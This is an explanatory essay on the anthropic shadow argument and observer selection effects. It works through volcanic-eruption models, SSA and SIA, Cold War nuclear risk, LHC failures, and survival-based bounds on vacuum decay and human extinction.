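The factor of 5.5 reappears in this argument as one of two opposing effects. Suppose that Jack has learned that no eruption was fatal but has not yet counted the eruptions. If someone tells him that P = p, he should expect to find a frequency of about

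p₀ = pq / (1 − p + pq)

This is the formula from the 2010 paper. It is lower than p because fewer eruptions mean fewer chances of a fatal one. The reverse formula gives the value of P that would make an observed frequency f most probable among survivors:

f₀ = f / (q + (1 − q)f)

With q = 1/10 and f = 1/11, f₀ is 1/2. So once Jack has taken his survival into account, learning that eruptions preceded 1 in 11 generations is evidence for a much higher rate, around 1 in 2. But his survival was already strong evidence for a rate close to zero. Thomas claims that the two effects cancel, leaving Jack confident that the rate is close to 1 in 11.

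Suppose the record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, neither fatal, with Q = 0.1. We can compare a billion planets where P is 1/11 with a billion where P is 1/2.

| | P = 1/11 | P = 1/2 | Which value it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planets at the start | 1 billion | 1 billion | Neither |
| Life survives all 22 periods | 153 million | 1,900 | 1/11, by about 79,000 to 1 |
| Life survives and there were exactly two eruptions | 2.8 million | 550 | 1/11, by about 5,000 to 1 |
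| Share of surviving planets with exactly two eruptions | 1.9% | 28% | 1/2, by about 15 to 1 |

The figure of 5,000 to 1 comes from the chance of two eruptions and 20 quiet periods in a given order under each value of P:

(1/11)² × (10/11)²⁰ ÷ (1/2)²² ≈ 5,150

The chance that life survives both eruptions is 1/100 for either value, so it cancels, just as Gemma's silence did.

Someone who treats survival as given will look only at the last row. The surviving planets have had two eruptions on average where P is 1/2, while about 80% of them have had none where P is 1/11. A record of two eruptions therefore seems to favour 1/2 by 15 to 1. That comparison is accurate, but it leaves out how few planets survive where P is 1/2.

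Jack wants to know which kind of planet he lives on. If the two kinds were equally common at the start, 2.8 million quiet planets and about 550 dangerous ones now have exactly his record, so the odds are about 5,000 to 1 that his planet is quiet. He can also reach this figure in two steps. Once he has allowed for his survival, the odds are 79,000 to 1 in favour of the quiet kind. Learning that there were two eruptions then shifts those odds by 15 to 1 towards the dangerous kind, which brings them to about 5,000 to 1.

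Thomas compares ignoring those earlier odds to base-rate neglect, a familiar mistake in medicine. If fewer than 1% of people with a disease test negative, a negative result is strong evidence of health. But a patient who was almost certain to have the disease before the test may still be more likely than not to have it.

Ćirković and colleagues are right that the few survivors on the dangerous planets will badly underestimate the eruption rate. But like the survivors with fair coins, they can't tell from the record that they are the unlucky ones.

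### Unknown deadliness and missing rocks

So far Jack has known how deadly eruptions are, which no geologist does. The 2010 paper has a second model that drops this assumption. There are N occasions for a disaster, each disaster happens with chance α and is lethal with chance β, and an observer finds k of them in the past. The probability of surviving with k disasters on record is

(N choose k) × αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

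Here α and β appear in separate factors. With the paper's uniform prior, the estimate of α is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is the ordinary rule of succession with no correction for survival. For two disasters in 22 periods, it is 1/8. The estimate of β is 1/(k + 2), or 1/4. This is well below the 0.9 assumed in the earlier example because surviving two eruptions is evidence that they are less deadly than that. If k is zero, the record gives no information about deadliness.

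So the paper's equations imply what Thomas defends. Ćirković and colleagues drew a different lesson. They expected simulations to show that the rates among surviving planets are "strongly biased" compared with the rates among all planets. The rates would be biased, but only because most survivors live on the safer planets, which gives a survivor good reason to expect a low rate.

The separation depends on two assumptions. One is that, before looking at the record, Jack thinks the frequency of eruptions is unrelated to their deadliness. If he thinks frequent eruptions tend to be mild, survival can change his estimate of how deadly eruptions are, and therefore his estimate of how frequent they are.

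The other is that the record is complete. Suppose Jack can read only the last 22 periods, which had two eruptions, but knows that life also survived the 22 periods before that, whose rocks have eroded away. If Q is 0.1, the value of P that best fits everything he knows is about 1 in 21, roughly half the frequency in the rocks he can read. Survival through the missing periods lowers his estimate because those periods probably had few eruptions, whereas the shadow argument would raise it.

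### The colour of the sky

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* had made much the same case in 2022 without the Martians. Crisford imagines catastrophes that kill nobody but could each permanently turn the sky from blue to green. After a million years, the sky is still blue. For any given rate of catastrophes, planets with blue skies will on average have had fewer of them than planets in general. It seems to follow that people under a blue sky should estimate a higher rate than the frequency in their records.

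That would be a mistake, because once they know how many catastrophes there have been, the colour of the sky depends only on that number and on the chance that each one changes the colour. The colour therefore gives them no more information about the rate. If they correct for the bias in their records, they must also count the blue sky as evidence for a low rate, and the two adjustments cancel exactly.

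Nobody's existence is at stake in this story, so a defender of the anthropic shadow has to explain why death would make a difference. Jonas Moss argued in the comments that people could have lived under a green sky, but nobody can observe their own non-existence. For a fair comparison, he imagined someone who generates worlds, throws away any with a green sky, and shows us only a blue one. In that set-up survival is guaranteed whatever the rate, and the figure of 15 to 1 in favour of the dangerous planets would be correct. Crisford answered that our position is very different, especially if there is only one world, because no other world would have replaced it if life on it had ended.

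Crisford then went back to the game of Russian roulette with one very dangerous gun and one nearly safe one. A player who has survived one shot must take another and can keep the same gun or switch. Players who plan to keep the same gun survive both shots about half the time, while players who plan to switch face one shot from each gun and survive both only about once in 1,000 games. A surviving player should therefore keep the same gun, whereas if survival carried no information, there would be no reason to prefer either. Similarly, if one of two planets is known to suffer far more catastrophes than the other, people who have seen few on their own planet should stay there.

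Moss at first thought it obvious that survival was uninformative here, but came to agree that the approach assumed existence when learning from the past and dropped that assumption when choosing what to do. Moss wrote that this "looks incoherent" and later added a note withdrawing the original objection.

### What a defender of the shadow must reject

One way to defend the anthropic shadow is to deny that survival is evidence. Jack would then take his existence as given and update only on the eruptions. This gives the 15 to 1 figure, but it repeats Sober's treatment of the firing squad and has the same problems.

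A more promising target is Thomas's explicit premise that if Jacob knows the chance of heads is p, his confidence in heads before the flip should also be p. This is hard to doubt for an ordinary coin, but less obvious when the result affects how many people will exist. If Jacob knew everything about a world except which person in it he was, his chance of being Jacob would be 1 in 10 in a world of 10 people and 1 in 100 in a world of 100. Learning that he is Jacob therefore favours the smaller world by 10 to 1. If heads would lead to the smaller world, his confidence in heads can match the known chance before he learns who he is or after, but not both.

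Thomas chooses the moment after you learn who you are, arguing that people should follow known chances in normal situations and that not knowing who you are is bizarre. Someone who chooses the moment before will think fatal eruptions are more likely than their known chance, because they leave fewer people. This view conflicts with Thomas's, but it still doesn't give the result that the anthropic shadow argument requires.

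In an example from Trammell's comment on Thomas's paper, a world lasts at most three years, with one observer in each year. The risk of extinction at the end of each year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both are equally probable at the start. An observer in the second year who ignores survival gives the higher risk a probability of 0.5. Ordinary updating gives 0.36. So does the *self-indication assumption*, under which your existence favours worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain. The *self-sampling assumption*, under which you reason as if you were a random observer in your world, gives 0.40. This is higher than 0.36 because a safer world would probably also have had an observer in the third year, which makes being in the second slightly less probable. Under both assumptions, survival is still evidence that the risk is low.

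Crisford did find one version that works, but it requires a vast number of inhabited planets. It also requires observers to compare themselves only with others at the same point in their planet's history, a choice Crisford considered arbitrary.

Nobody seems to have published a direct defence of the 2010 calculation since Thomas's paper. Recent work is more about whether our existence counts as evidence. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of reasoning is not specific to observers and applies to anything that might or might not have entered a sample. If Burock is right, it is fair to use barking dogs and green skies as comparisons.

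Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, count existence as part of the evidence. They multiply the probability that a particular observer, Alice, exists by the probability of picking her from all observers. They compare this to running a simulation once and recording either that no observers appeared or the details of one picked at random. This procedure keeps the empty results that Moss's generator of worlds discards, so Alice learns something from the fact that she exists. If the method were applied to eruptions, the second factor would still favour worlds with fewer observers, so the results might not agree exactly with Thomas's.

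The question is still open, however. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) examines whether the existence of life supports the view that many histories are equally real. Its first listed objection is that perhaps we should assume life from the start instead of treating it as evidence. The paper replies that a selection effect explains why we don't observe a lifeless world but not why there is life to do any observing, and it acknowledges that the rest of its argument depends on this reply.

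The anthropic shadow idea also appears in less careful forms. When akarlin (2025), in *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* applied it to world politics, a commenter compared the idea to believing that a God-given psychic power "systematically protects our civilization from extinction". The 2010 paper does not imply such protection. In its example, people who survive one period still face a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in the next, and a 9 in 10 chance of dying if it comes.

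## What surviving the Cold War shows about nuclear risk

Superpowers have never fought a nuclear war, so there are no past cases to count, as there are with volcanic eruptions. Some people think the absence of such wars is no evidence about the risk, a view that Jessica Taylor (2023) describes and disputes in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. They argue that nuclear war could have wiped out humanity in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, and you would still have been born in one of the others. You would find that humanity had survived however great the danger was, so they conclude that you can't learn anything about the danger from its survival.

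*Anthropics made easy?* argues briefly that survival can hardly be evidence of danger and is unlikely to be irrelevant, so it must be evidence of safety. This won't persuade someone who has a reason to think survival is irrelevant. The firing squad example is a better reply for people who were alive in 1950, because they lived through the danger. Someone born in 1995 did not, so they need a rule for what to infer from the fact that they exist.

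### Two rules for reasoning from existence

The two best-known rules, both of which appear in Philip Trammell's three-year example, are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Taylor describes each as a way of drawing lots. Under SSA, you imagine drawing a universe from those that have observers, with odds set by their prior probabilities, and then drawing one of its observers at random to be you. Under SIA, the odds in the first draw are also proportional to each universe's population, so if two universes have the same prior probability and one has twice as many people, you are twice as likely to be in that one.

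Burock uses wolves to explain the difference between SSA and SIA. In the first case, a forest holds a single pack, of either 5 or 10 wolves with equal probability, and someone is certain to show you a wolf. Seeing it gives you no evidence about the size of the pack. In the second case, both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, so it is twice as likely to belong to the pack of 10 as to the pack of 5. SSA treats your existence like the sighting in the first case, and SIA treats it like the sighting in the second.

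Both rules have consequences that most people find hard to accept. Suppose humanity will number either a billion or a trillion people, with equal probability, and you know that you are the 45,639,104th. Under SSA, you are a thousand times as likely to have that position if the population is the smaller one, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 that humanity will end early. This is the *doomsday argument*. Under SIA, the larger population starts with a 1,000 to 1 advantage, which cancels this effect and leaves the odds even. But SIA also implies that if two theories fit the data equally well and one predicts a trillion times as many observers, that theory is a trillion times as probable.

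SSA also requires a *reference class*, the set of observers you imagine yourself drawn from. It might include everyone who ever lives, or only people in exactly your situation, and philosophers disagree about how to choose it. SIA gives much the same answers whichever class you use.

Taylor applied both rules to a universe with one inhabited world. The world's nuclear risk is either high or low, and a cold war either happens or doesn't, with all four combinations equally probable. A cold war would kill everyone with probability 99% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. A billion people live before the time when the war might happen, and another billion live after it unless the war has killed everyone.

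| World | Prior probability | People in total | People living after a cold war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk, cold war, extinction | 24.75% | 1 billion | None |
| High risk, cold war, survival | 0.25% | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Low risk, cold war, extinction | 2.5% | 1 billion | None |
| Low risk, cold war, survival | 22.5% | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| No cold war, high or low risk | 50% | 2 billion | None |

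If you find yourself living after a cold war, you must be in one of the two worlds that survived one. Under SSA, you multiply the prior probability of each world by the share of its people who live after the cold war, which is one half in both. Under SIA, you multiply by the number of such people, which is a billion in both. Both methods leave the ratio of the priors unchanged at 22.5% to 0.25%, so the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of low risk.

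Before you learn when you live, the probability of high risk is 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA, which gives high-risk worlds less weight because they tend to have fewer people. After you learn this, the probability is 1.1% under both. Taylor shows that the rules can give different final answers only if the worlds that are still possible have different populations, and here both have two billion people.

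The odds are so high because the two hypotheses are so far apart. Survival is strong evidence against a 99% risk but barely distinguishes a 10% risk from a 1% risk, since the chances of surviving those are 90% and 99%. The odds also depend on the prior, and someone who began 99% sure that the risk was high would end up almost evenly divided. Even at odds of 90 to 1, a second cold war of the same kind would have an 11% chance of killing everyone.

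So far we have assumed, as in the shadow argument, that a nuclear war would kill everyone. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* objects that many people would survive one. (MAD is mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack if a war would destroy both.) Taylor also reports Michael Vassar's point that if high risk were still probable, we should expect to find the remains of an earlier nuclear war. A commenter in *Nuclear war anthropics*, a forum discussion, guessed that after a war that killed a billion people, a tenth as many would be interested in questions like this one. Using that figure with Taylor's risks, about 91% of the people asking this question after a high-risk cold war would have a nuclear war in their past, compared with about 1% after a low-risk one. Because we have no such war in our past, even someone who considers only what survivors would see should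 favour low risk by about 11 to 1.

### Adding a second planet

Taylor's two rules agree partly because there is only one inhabited world. They also agree on Trammell's example, where the risk is either 1/2 or 1/10, if the planet lasts at most two periods instead of three. Under both rules, an observer in the second period should assign the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or about 0.357. In the forum discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden added a second planet that faces the same risk but whose survival is independent of the first's. SIA still gives 0.357, but SSA gives about 0.385.

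The difference comes from the total number of observers. Suppose you are alive in the second period. If the other planet has also survived, there are four observers, and a random draw would pick you with probability 1/4. If the other planet has died, there are three, and the probability is 1/3. The other planet dies more often when the risk is high, so your average chance of selection is about 29% at the higher risk and 26% at the lower one. Under SSA, this slightly raises the probability that the risk is high. SIA gives extra weight to universes with more observers, which cancels the effect exactly.

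Finnveden first described this as an anthropic shadow. Trammell answered that it is a remnant of the doomsday argument, and Finnveden found this convincing. Comparing the two periods supports Trammell's explanation. In the first period, before anyone has survived anything, SSA already gives the higher risk a probability of 0.57, while SIA gives 0.5. After survival, these fall to 0.385 and 0.357. Survival is therefore slightly stronger evidence of safety under SSA than under SIA, and the remaining gap comes from the difference in the first period.

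The gap also stays small. With a vast number of planets, SSA gives only 0.41. The gap disappears if each planet has its own level of risk, or if the universe contains a large enough population whose size doesn't depend on the risk.

In a full anthropic shadow, the probability would stay at 0.5. Finnveden suggested that this would require the narrow reference class that Crisford had called arbitrary, which contains only people at the same stage of history as you. If there are very many planets, somebody reaches the second period whatever the risk, so if you could only ever have been one of those people, reaching it gives you no evidence about the risk.

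The reference class itself is hard to define. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford asks whether we should compare ourselves with observers 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after their species learned to speak. Bostrom himself says we should trust this kind of reasoning only when its conclusion doesn't depend much on the reference class. He rejects the doomsday argument on this basis, and Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow fails the same test.

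### If some world was bound to survive

The shadow also needs the other planets. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, considers M planets on which life arises with the same unknown chance v. An observer using a rule of the SSA type weights each value of v by

1 − (1 − v)ᴹ

which is the chance that at least one planet has life. With one planet, this is just v, so the observer learns from existing in the ordinary way. As M grows, it approaches 1 for every value of v, and existing tells the observer nothing.

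The formula also applies to Taylor's example if v is the chance of surviving a cold war, which is either 1% or 90%. Suppose many worlds go through a cold war, all with the same level of risk.

| Number of worlds | Odds of low risk, given that some world survived | Odds of low risk, given that this world survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.6 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
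| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

If there are many worlds, what our survival shows depends on whether the evidence is that some world survived or that this one did. Philosophers and physicists have the same dispute about the constants of nature. Nobody is puzzled that Earth is at a suitable distance from the Sun, since there are so many planets. Many people explain the life-permitting constants the same way, by supposing that there are many universes. Crisford points out that this explanation treats the probability that we exist as the probability that observers exist somewhere. Anyone who accepts it seems bound to treat the Cold War similarly. Our survival would then need no explanation beyond a large number of worlds, and it would not show that nuclear deterrence is safe.

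A common objection is that other worlds don't affect this one, just as other firing squads don't affect the aim of the marksmen facing Leslie's prisoner. On this view, appealing to other worlds is the same mistake a casino visitor makes when he sees a double six and concludes that the players must have been rolling all night.

Barlow also objects, more formally, that when you know a specific fact, you can't replace it with a weaker fact that follows from it. The physicists Hartle and Srednicki imagined a universe that goes through many cycles, with observers in some of them. In one theory every cycle is red, and in the other only a few are. We find that ours is red. Hartle and Srednicki compared the theories by the chance each gives that somebody, in some cycle, sees red. If there are 1,000 cycles, observers are almost certain in each, and the second theory has only one red cycle, this leaves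 the theories about equally probable. Barlow instead uses the fact that *we* see red, which lowers the probability of the second theory to 1 in 1,001 under both types of rule. Hartle and Srednicki's method also implies that the probabilities of our seeing red and our seeing blue can add up to more than one, which is impossible.

In their favour, "we" is hard to define in advance. Before there were any observers, nobody could point to our cycle and predict its colour, and Barlow thinks they were right to be uneasy about this. The difficulty is serious for the constants of nature but matters much less for the Cold War, because people in 1950 could identify their own world without knowing what would happen to it. "This world will survive" was a prediction that could have turned out false. Someone can therefore accept many universes as an explanation of the constants and still count our survival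 as evidence about nuclear risk.

People born since then can consult those who were alive at the time. Barlow proposes that an observer whose existence depended on an experiment and an outside observer should agree about its outcome once they have shared everything they know. A grandmother who remembers 1962 isn't quite an outside observer, since a war could have killed her, but that only puts her in the same position as the prisoner facing the firing squad. Her granddaughter has no information that would justify a different estimate. Some philosophers reject principles of this kind, and Barlow's sometimes conflicts with SSA, so this argument won't settle the question for everyone.

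### Close calls and a broken collider

The Cold War passed without a nuclear war, but it left evidence of its dangers. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to a government report, a single switch stopped one of them from exploding. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships trapped the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew did not know whether war had broken out. By some accounts, officers wanted to fire its nuclear torpedo and Vasili Arkhipov talked them out of it. Even after the Cold War, in January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked like an incoming missile to Russian radar operators, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate.

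*Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 conversation in which the podcaster Julia Galef said she would have given many nuclear crises about a 25% chance of leading to war. She noticed that, taken together, these estimates make our survival look very surprising. Ten crises at 25% each, for example, leave only a 5.6% chance of avoiding war. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that such a high combined risk suggests something may be wrong with the estimates.

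The discussion began with a post about why neither of them mentioned selection. If anthropic effects had distorted the record, each estimate would look reasonable alone, but together they would look too high. The same would be true if people simply overestimated the danger of each crisis, and survival is evidence for this explanation. The chance of getting through ten crises without war is about 60% if each carries a 5% risk, but only about 6% if each carries a 25% risk. One commenter argued that if either a small miracle or a much greater one could have saved you, it was probably the small one.

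Another commenter argued that peace is weaker evidence about nuclear risk for a family in Washington, whom a war would probably have killed, than for people in New Zealand. The commenter added that the family should treat reports from New Zealand as biased, like those of a drug company that hides bad results. The comparison fails because a drug company can keep quiet about a harmful drug, but nobody in New Zealand could truthfully report peace after a nuclear war.

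People have made the same selection argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that broke down in September 2008, shortly after it started up. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how many failures should make us suspect that a working collider would have killed us.

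A commenter, Z. M. Davis, calculated that after thirteen failures, the collider would be more likely deadly than not. The calculation assumes that the initial odds are a billion to one against the collider being deadly, and that a harmless collider fails one time in five. If the collider is deadly, survivors see only failures, so Davis put the chance of observing a failure in that case at nearly 1. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by about five, and thirteen failures multiply them by about 1.2 billion.

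A commenter called simon found the mistake in Davis's argument. Survival rules out only one possibility, that the collider is deadly and works. It doesn't change how probable "deadly but broken" is compared with "harmless but broken", because a magnet's chance of failing doesn't depend on what the machine would have done later. After thirteen failures, the odds against danger are still a billion to one. Davis used survival to raise the chance of a failure if the collider is deadly, but didn't also count survival as evidence that the collider isn't deadly. The two adjustments cancel, as they do in Thomas's argument about eruptions.

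Yudkowsky objected that learning that the collider failed is different from learning that it failed and that one survived. Benya Fallenstein correctly replied that these are the same event if every failure guarantees survival. Fallenstein also considered a quantum universe that splits into branches. The number of branches with a broken collider is the same whether or not a working one would be deadly, so the breakdowns aren't evidence of danger even in such a universe.

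In *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, a commenter pointed out that if survival is no evidence about whether the collider is deadly, then by Bayes' rule our chance of survival is the same whether or not it is deadly, and we have no reason to worry about switching it on. The reply was that the probabilities for what we expect to see may differ from the ones we use to make decisions. That avoids the contradiction, but it means we can't use the first kind of probability to judge safety.

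The collider's breakdowns would be evidence of danger if the danger made them more likely. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought secret saboteurs were a more probable explanation for repeated failures than a deadly machine. If the saboteurs knew something about the risk, their success would be a reason for concern. Otherwise, repeated failures mostly show that the collider is unreliable. Its years of successful runs since then provide evidence of safety that no breakdown could.

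Similarly, avoiding nuclear war in a crisis is some evidence of how often crises happen and how often they lead to war, but not of whether such a war would kill everyone.

### When nobody knows how deadly a crisis is

Dynomight multiplies a 4% yearly chance of a crisis as severe as the Cuban Missile Crisis by a 25% chance that it escalates, which gives a 1% risk of nuclear war each year. A near miss raises the estimated rate of crises, because it is one more crisis, but lowers the estimated chance that a crisis escalates, because it did not lead to war.

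With a uniform prior on deadliness, the rule of succession applies to crises as it did to days. After k survived crises, the chance that the next one is fatal is 1/(k + 2), or 1/12 after ten.

The rate of crises can have a uniform prior too. If k of the 45 years of a cold war contained a crisis, and none contained more than one, the chance of a crisis next year is then (k + 1)/47.

| Crises survived in 45 years | Chance of a crisis next year | Chance that a crisis is fatal | Risk for the year |
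| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.1% | 1/2 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 1/3 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 1/5 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 1/12 | 2.0% |

With these priors, each near miss slightly raises the estimated yearly risk. Compared with none, ten near misses make crises look eleven times as frequent but a sixth as deadly, so the estimate almost doubles. It stays below 1/47, or 2.1%, however many near misses there were.

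Other priors can give very different answers. Someone certain that a quarter of crises are fatal would learn from near misses only how often crises occur, so ten near misses would raise their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.5% to 5.9%. Someone who knew exactly how often crises occur, but not how deadly they are, should feel safer after surviving each one. So whether a near miss should reassure someone depends on whether they are more uncertain about how often crises occur or about how deadly they are.

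Sixty-two years without nuclear war is still a short record, however we divide it up. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of surviving that long without one would be about 54%. Dynomight calculates that those 62 years should lower an average estimate of 1% a year to 0.637% if the prior is broad, but only to 0.986% if it is narrow. Dynomight prefers the broad prior because nobody understands geopolitics well enough to be sure the risk is close to 1%.

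All these calculations treat crises as alike and the risk as constant, though weapons, leaders and warning systems have changed a great deal since 1962. It is also unclear what counts as a crisis. If we include accidents like the one in North Carolina, crises become more common and less deadly. Some near misses stay secret for decades. The story of the torpedo on B-59 became widely known only in 2002, so a Western analyst in 1970 would have left it out. With the priors in the table, counting nine crises instead of ten raises the estimated deadliness from 1/12 to 1/11 and lowers the yearly risk from 1.95% to 1.93%.

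## How often planets are destroyed and species die out

The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If survival is evidence of safety, records this long should be much stronger evidence than 62 years without a nuclear war. Two groups of researchers have used them to put limits on natural dangers. Both suspected that survival might be uninformative, so they looked for limits that would hold even if it were.

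### Earth's late formation

Some people feared that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, might set off *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If a small region changed to a more stable one, a bubble of the new state would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A safety report argued that if vacuum decay is possible, natural events such as cosmic ray collisions are far more likely to cause it than the accelerator.

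That is reassuring only if the natural disasters are rare. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that we cannot infer this from Earth's survival, on the same grounds as the later paper on the anthropic shadow. They wrote that vacuum decay could sterilise the average region of space every 10,000 years and still be consistent with our survival.

Astronomers can check for most other cosmic disasters by looking at other planets and stars. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and many stars have lasted more than 10 billion. Vacuum decay is harder to check for because its bubble travels almost as fast as the light that would warn us of it, so nobody could see it destroy another planet and survive to record it.

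Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. A planet that forms late has to escape destruction for longer before observers evolve on it. If vacuum decay were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, so Earth's late formation is evidence that vacuum decay is not frequent.

In their model, a region of space survives until time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time before destruction. If habitable planets form at a rate f(t), the formation dates that observers find follow the distribution

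f∗(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The time that observers take to evolve does not affect the distribution. If a planet forms at time t and observers take a further time s to evolve, the region has to survive until t + s, which has probability e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ). The second factor is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels when the distribution is rescaled to add up to one. This is useful because nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but it assumes that they take equally long on planets formed early and late.

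Tegmark and Bostrom calculated how many observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth, using an estimate of when habitable planets formed. If the average time before a planet is destroyed (τ) were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on such a planet, so they ruled out shorter times at 95% confidence. The limit is 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. The Brookhaven report estimated that natural events would trigger a catastrophe at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that accelerators add a risk of at most 1 in 10¹² a year.

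They thought that errors in the planet data could shift the results by about 20%, and that the uneven spread of matter and cosmic rays across space would have a smaller effect. Later work supports the view that Earth formed late. Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, found that Earth formed after about 80% of the similar planets that now exist. But they warn that a civilisation that took longer to develop would have seen more planets form after its own, and so would have judged its planet to be early. Earth formed earlier than at least 92% of all the planets that will ever form. These future planets hardly affect the limit, because with τ at 2.5 billion years, only about 1 region in 250 would have lasted even until now.

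Changing the share of planets that formed before Earth would affect the limit more. In *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) estimated that the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us contains around 10¹⁸ habitable Earths, and that a few times 10¹⁷ of them are older than ours. That suggests a share well below 80%, which would weaken the limit.

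### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated an upper bound on the yearly risk of human extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. If the chance of extinction is μ a year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). For each value of μ, they calculated how much more probable our survival so far would be if the rate were 1 in 100 million a year.

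| Record of survival | Length in years | Annual risk that explains it 10 times worse | Annual risk that explains it a million times worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

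These figures compare likelihoods and leave out the prior. Someone could still believe afterwards that the risk was 1 in 14,000, but only if they had started with odds of more than a million to one in favour of it.

The calculation treats our survival so far as unbiased evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that only a species with a long history could develop science and study its own past, so any species that did would find a long record of survival. They called this step "observerhood" and recalculated the likelihoods assuming that humans reached it before dying out. They tried four models of how observerhood arises: by chance at a constant rate, by chance at a rate that rises over time, through several chance steps that must happen in order, or after a fixed time.

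If the extinction rate is constant, the correction is small. Even if observerhood normally takes billions of years, the limit of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The reason resembles the argument from Earth's late formation. If a species typically lasts 1,000 years and observerhood is expected to take a million, the few species that reach it will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they will have short survival records. Our long record is therefore evidence against such a high extinction rate.

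These early observers cannot exist if observerhood always takes exactly 200,000 years. Every species that reaches it then finds a record at least that long, so on this method the record gives no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this fixed-time version implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humans would last 200,000 years only about once in 485 million tries (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). They argued that if we are willing to believe in luck like that, we should not be certain that nobody could develop science early. The version with several steps needs 16 of them to make our record unsurprising at an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, and it then gives less than a one in a trillion chance of observers within 10,000 years.

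They also had some archaeological evidence. Modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago. A gap of more than 100,000 years between human groups is hard to reconcile with a fixed timetable.

Other species provide a check that does not depend on our own survival. The highest estimate cited for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per species each year. The median human-like species lasted about 970,000 years after adjustment for gaps in the fossil record, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million. Eighteen mass extinctions have occurred in 541 million years, about one every 30 million. These figures are all consistent with the limits on the extinction rate for *Homo sapiens*. One estimate is that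 large supervolcanic eruptions occur every 17,000 years, which is too often for most of them to cause human extinction, and evidence from Toba also suggests that they do not.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Even if only one such war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the limit of 1 in 14,000.

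### What changes when survival counts

Thomas thinks that neither correction was needed. He compares three likelihoods, which are easiest to follow for human extinction. Let T be how long humanity lasts and S the time it takes to reach observerhood, both in years. The uncorrected likelihood is

L(μ) = P(T ≥ 200,000 | μ) = e^(−200,000μ)

and the corrected one is

L∗(μ) = P(T ≥ 200,000 | T ≥ S, μ)

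The correction takes it as given that humans became observers before dying out (T ≥ S). Thomas objects that this is itself evidence about μ, since a species is less likely to get that far when extinction is frequent. We also know that humans have already become observers, which is more than L∗ assumes. The likelihood of everything we know is

L∗∗(μ) = P(T ≥ 200,000 ≥ S | μ) = P(S ≤ 200,000 | T ≥ 200,000) × L(μ)

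The factor in front of L is the chance that humans who last 200,000 years become observers within that time. If this chance does not depend on μ, L∗∗ is L multiplied by a constant, which cancels when we compare two rates. A rate of 1 in 100 million a year still makes our survival a million times more likely than a rate of 1 in 14,000 does. This holds whichever version of observerhood is correct, including the fixed-time version, in which L∗ can be 1 for every rate.

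So Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to argue that early observers were possible. The practical difference is small, because three of their four versions barely changed the limits anyway unless they were set close to the fixed-time version. Thomas's result matters most to someone who believes that science needs 200,000 years to develop. That person can accept the long delay and still count our survival through it as evidence about the risk of extinction.

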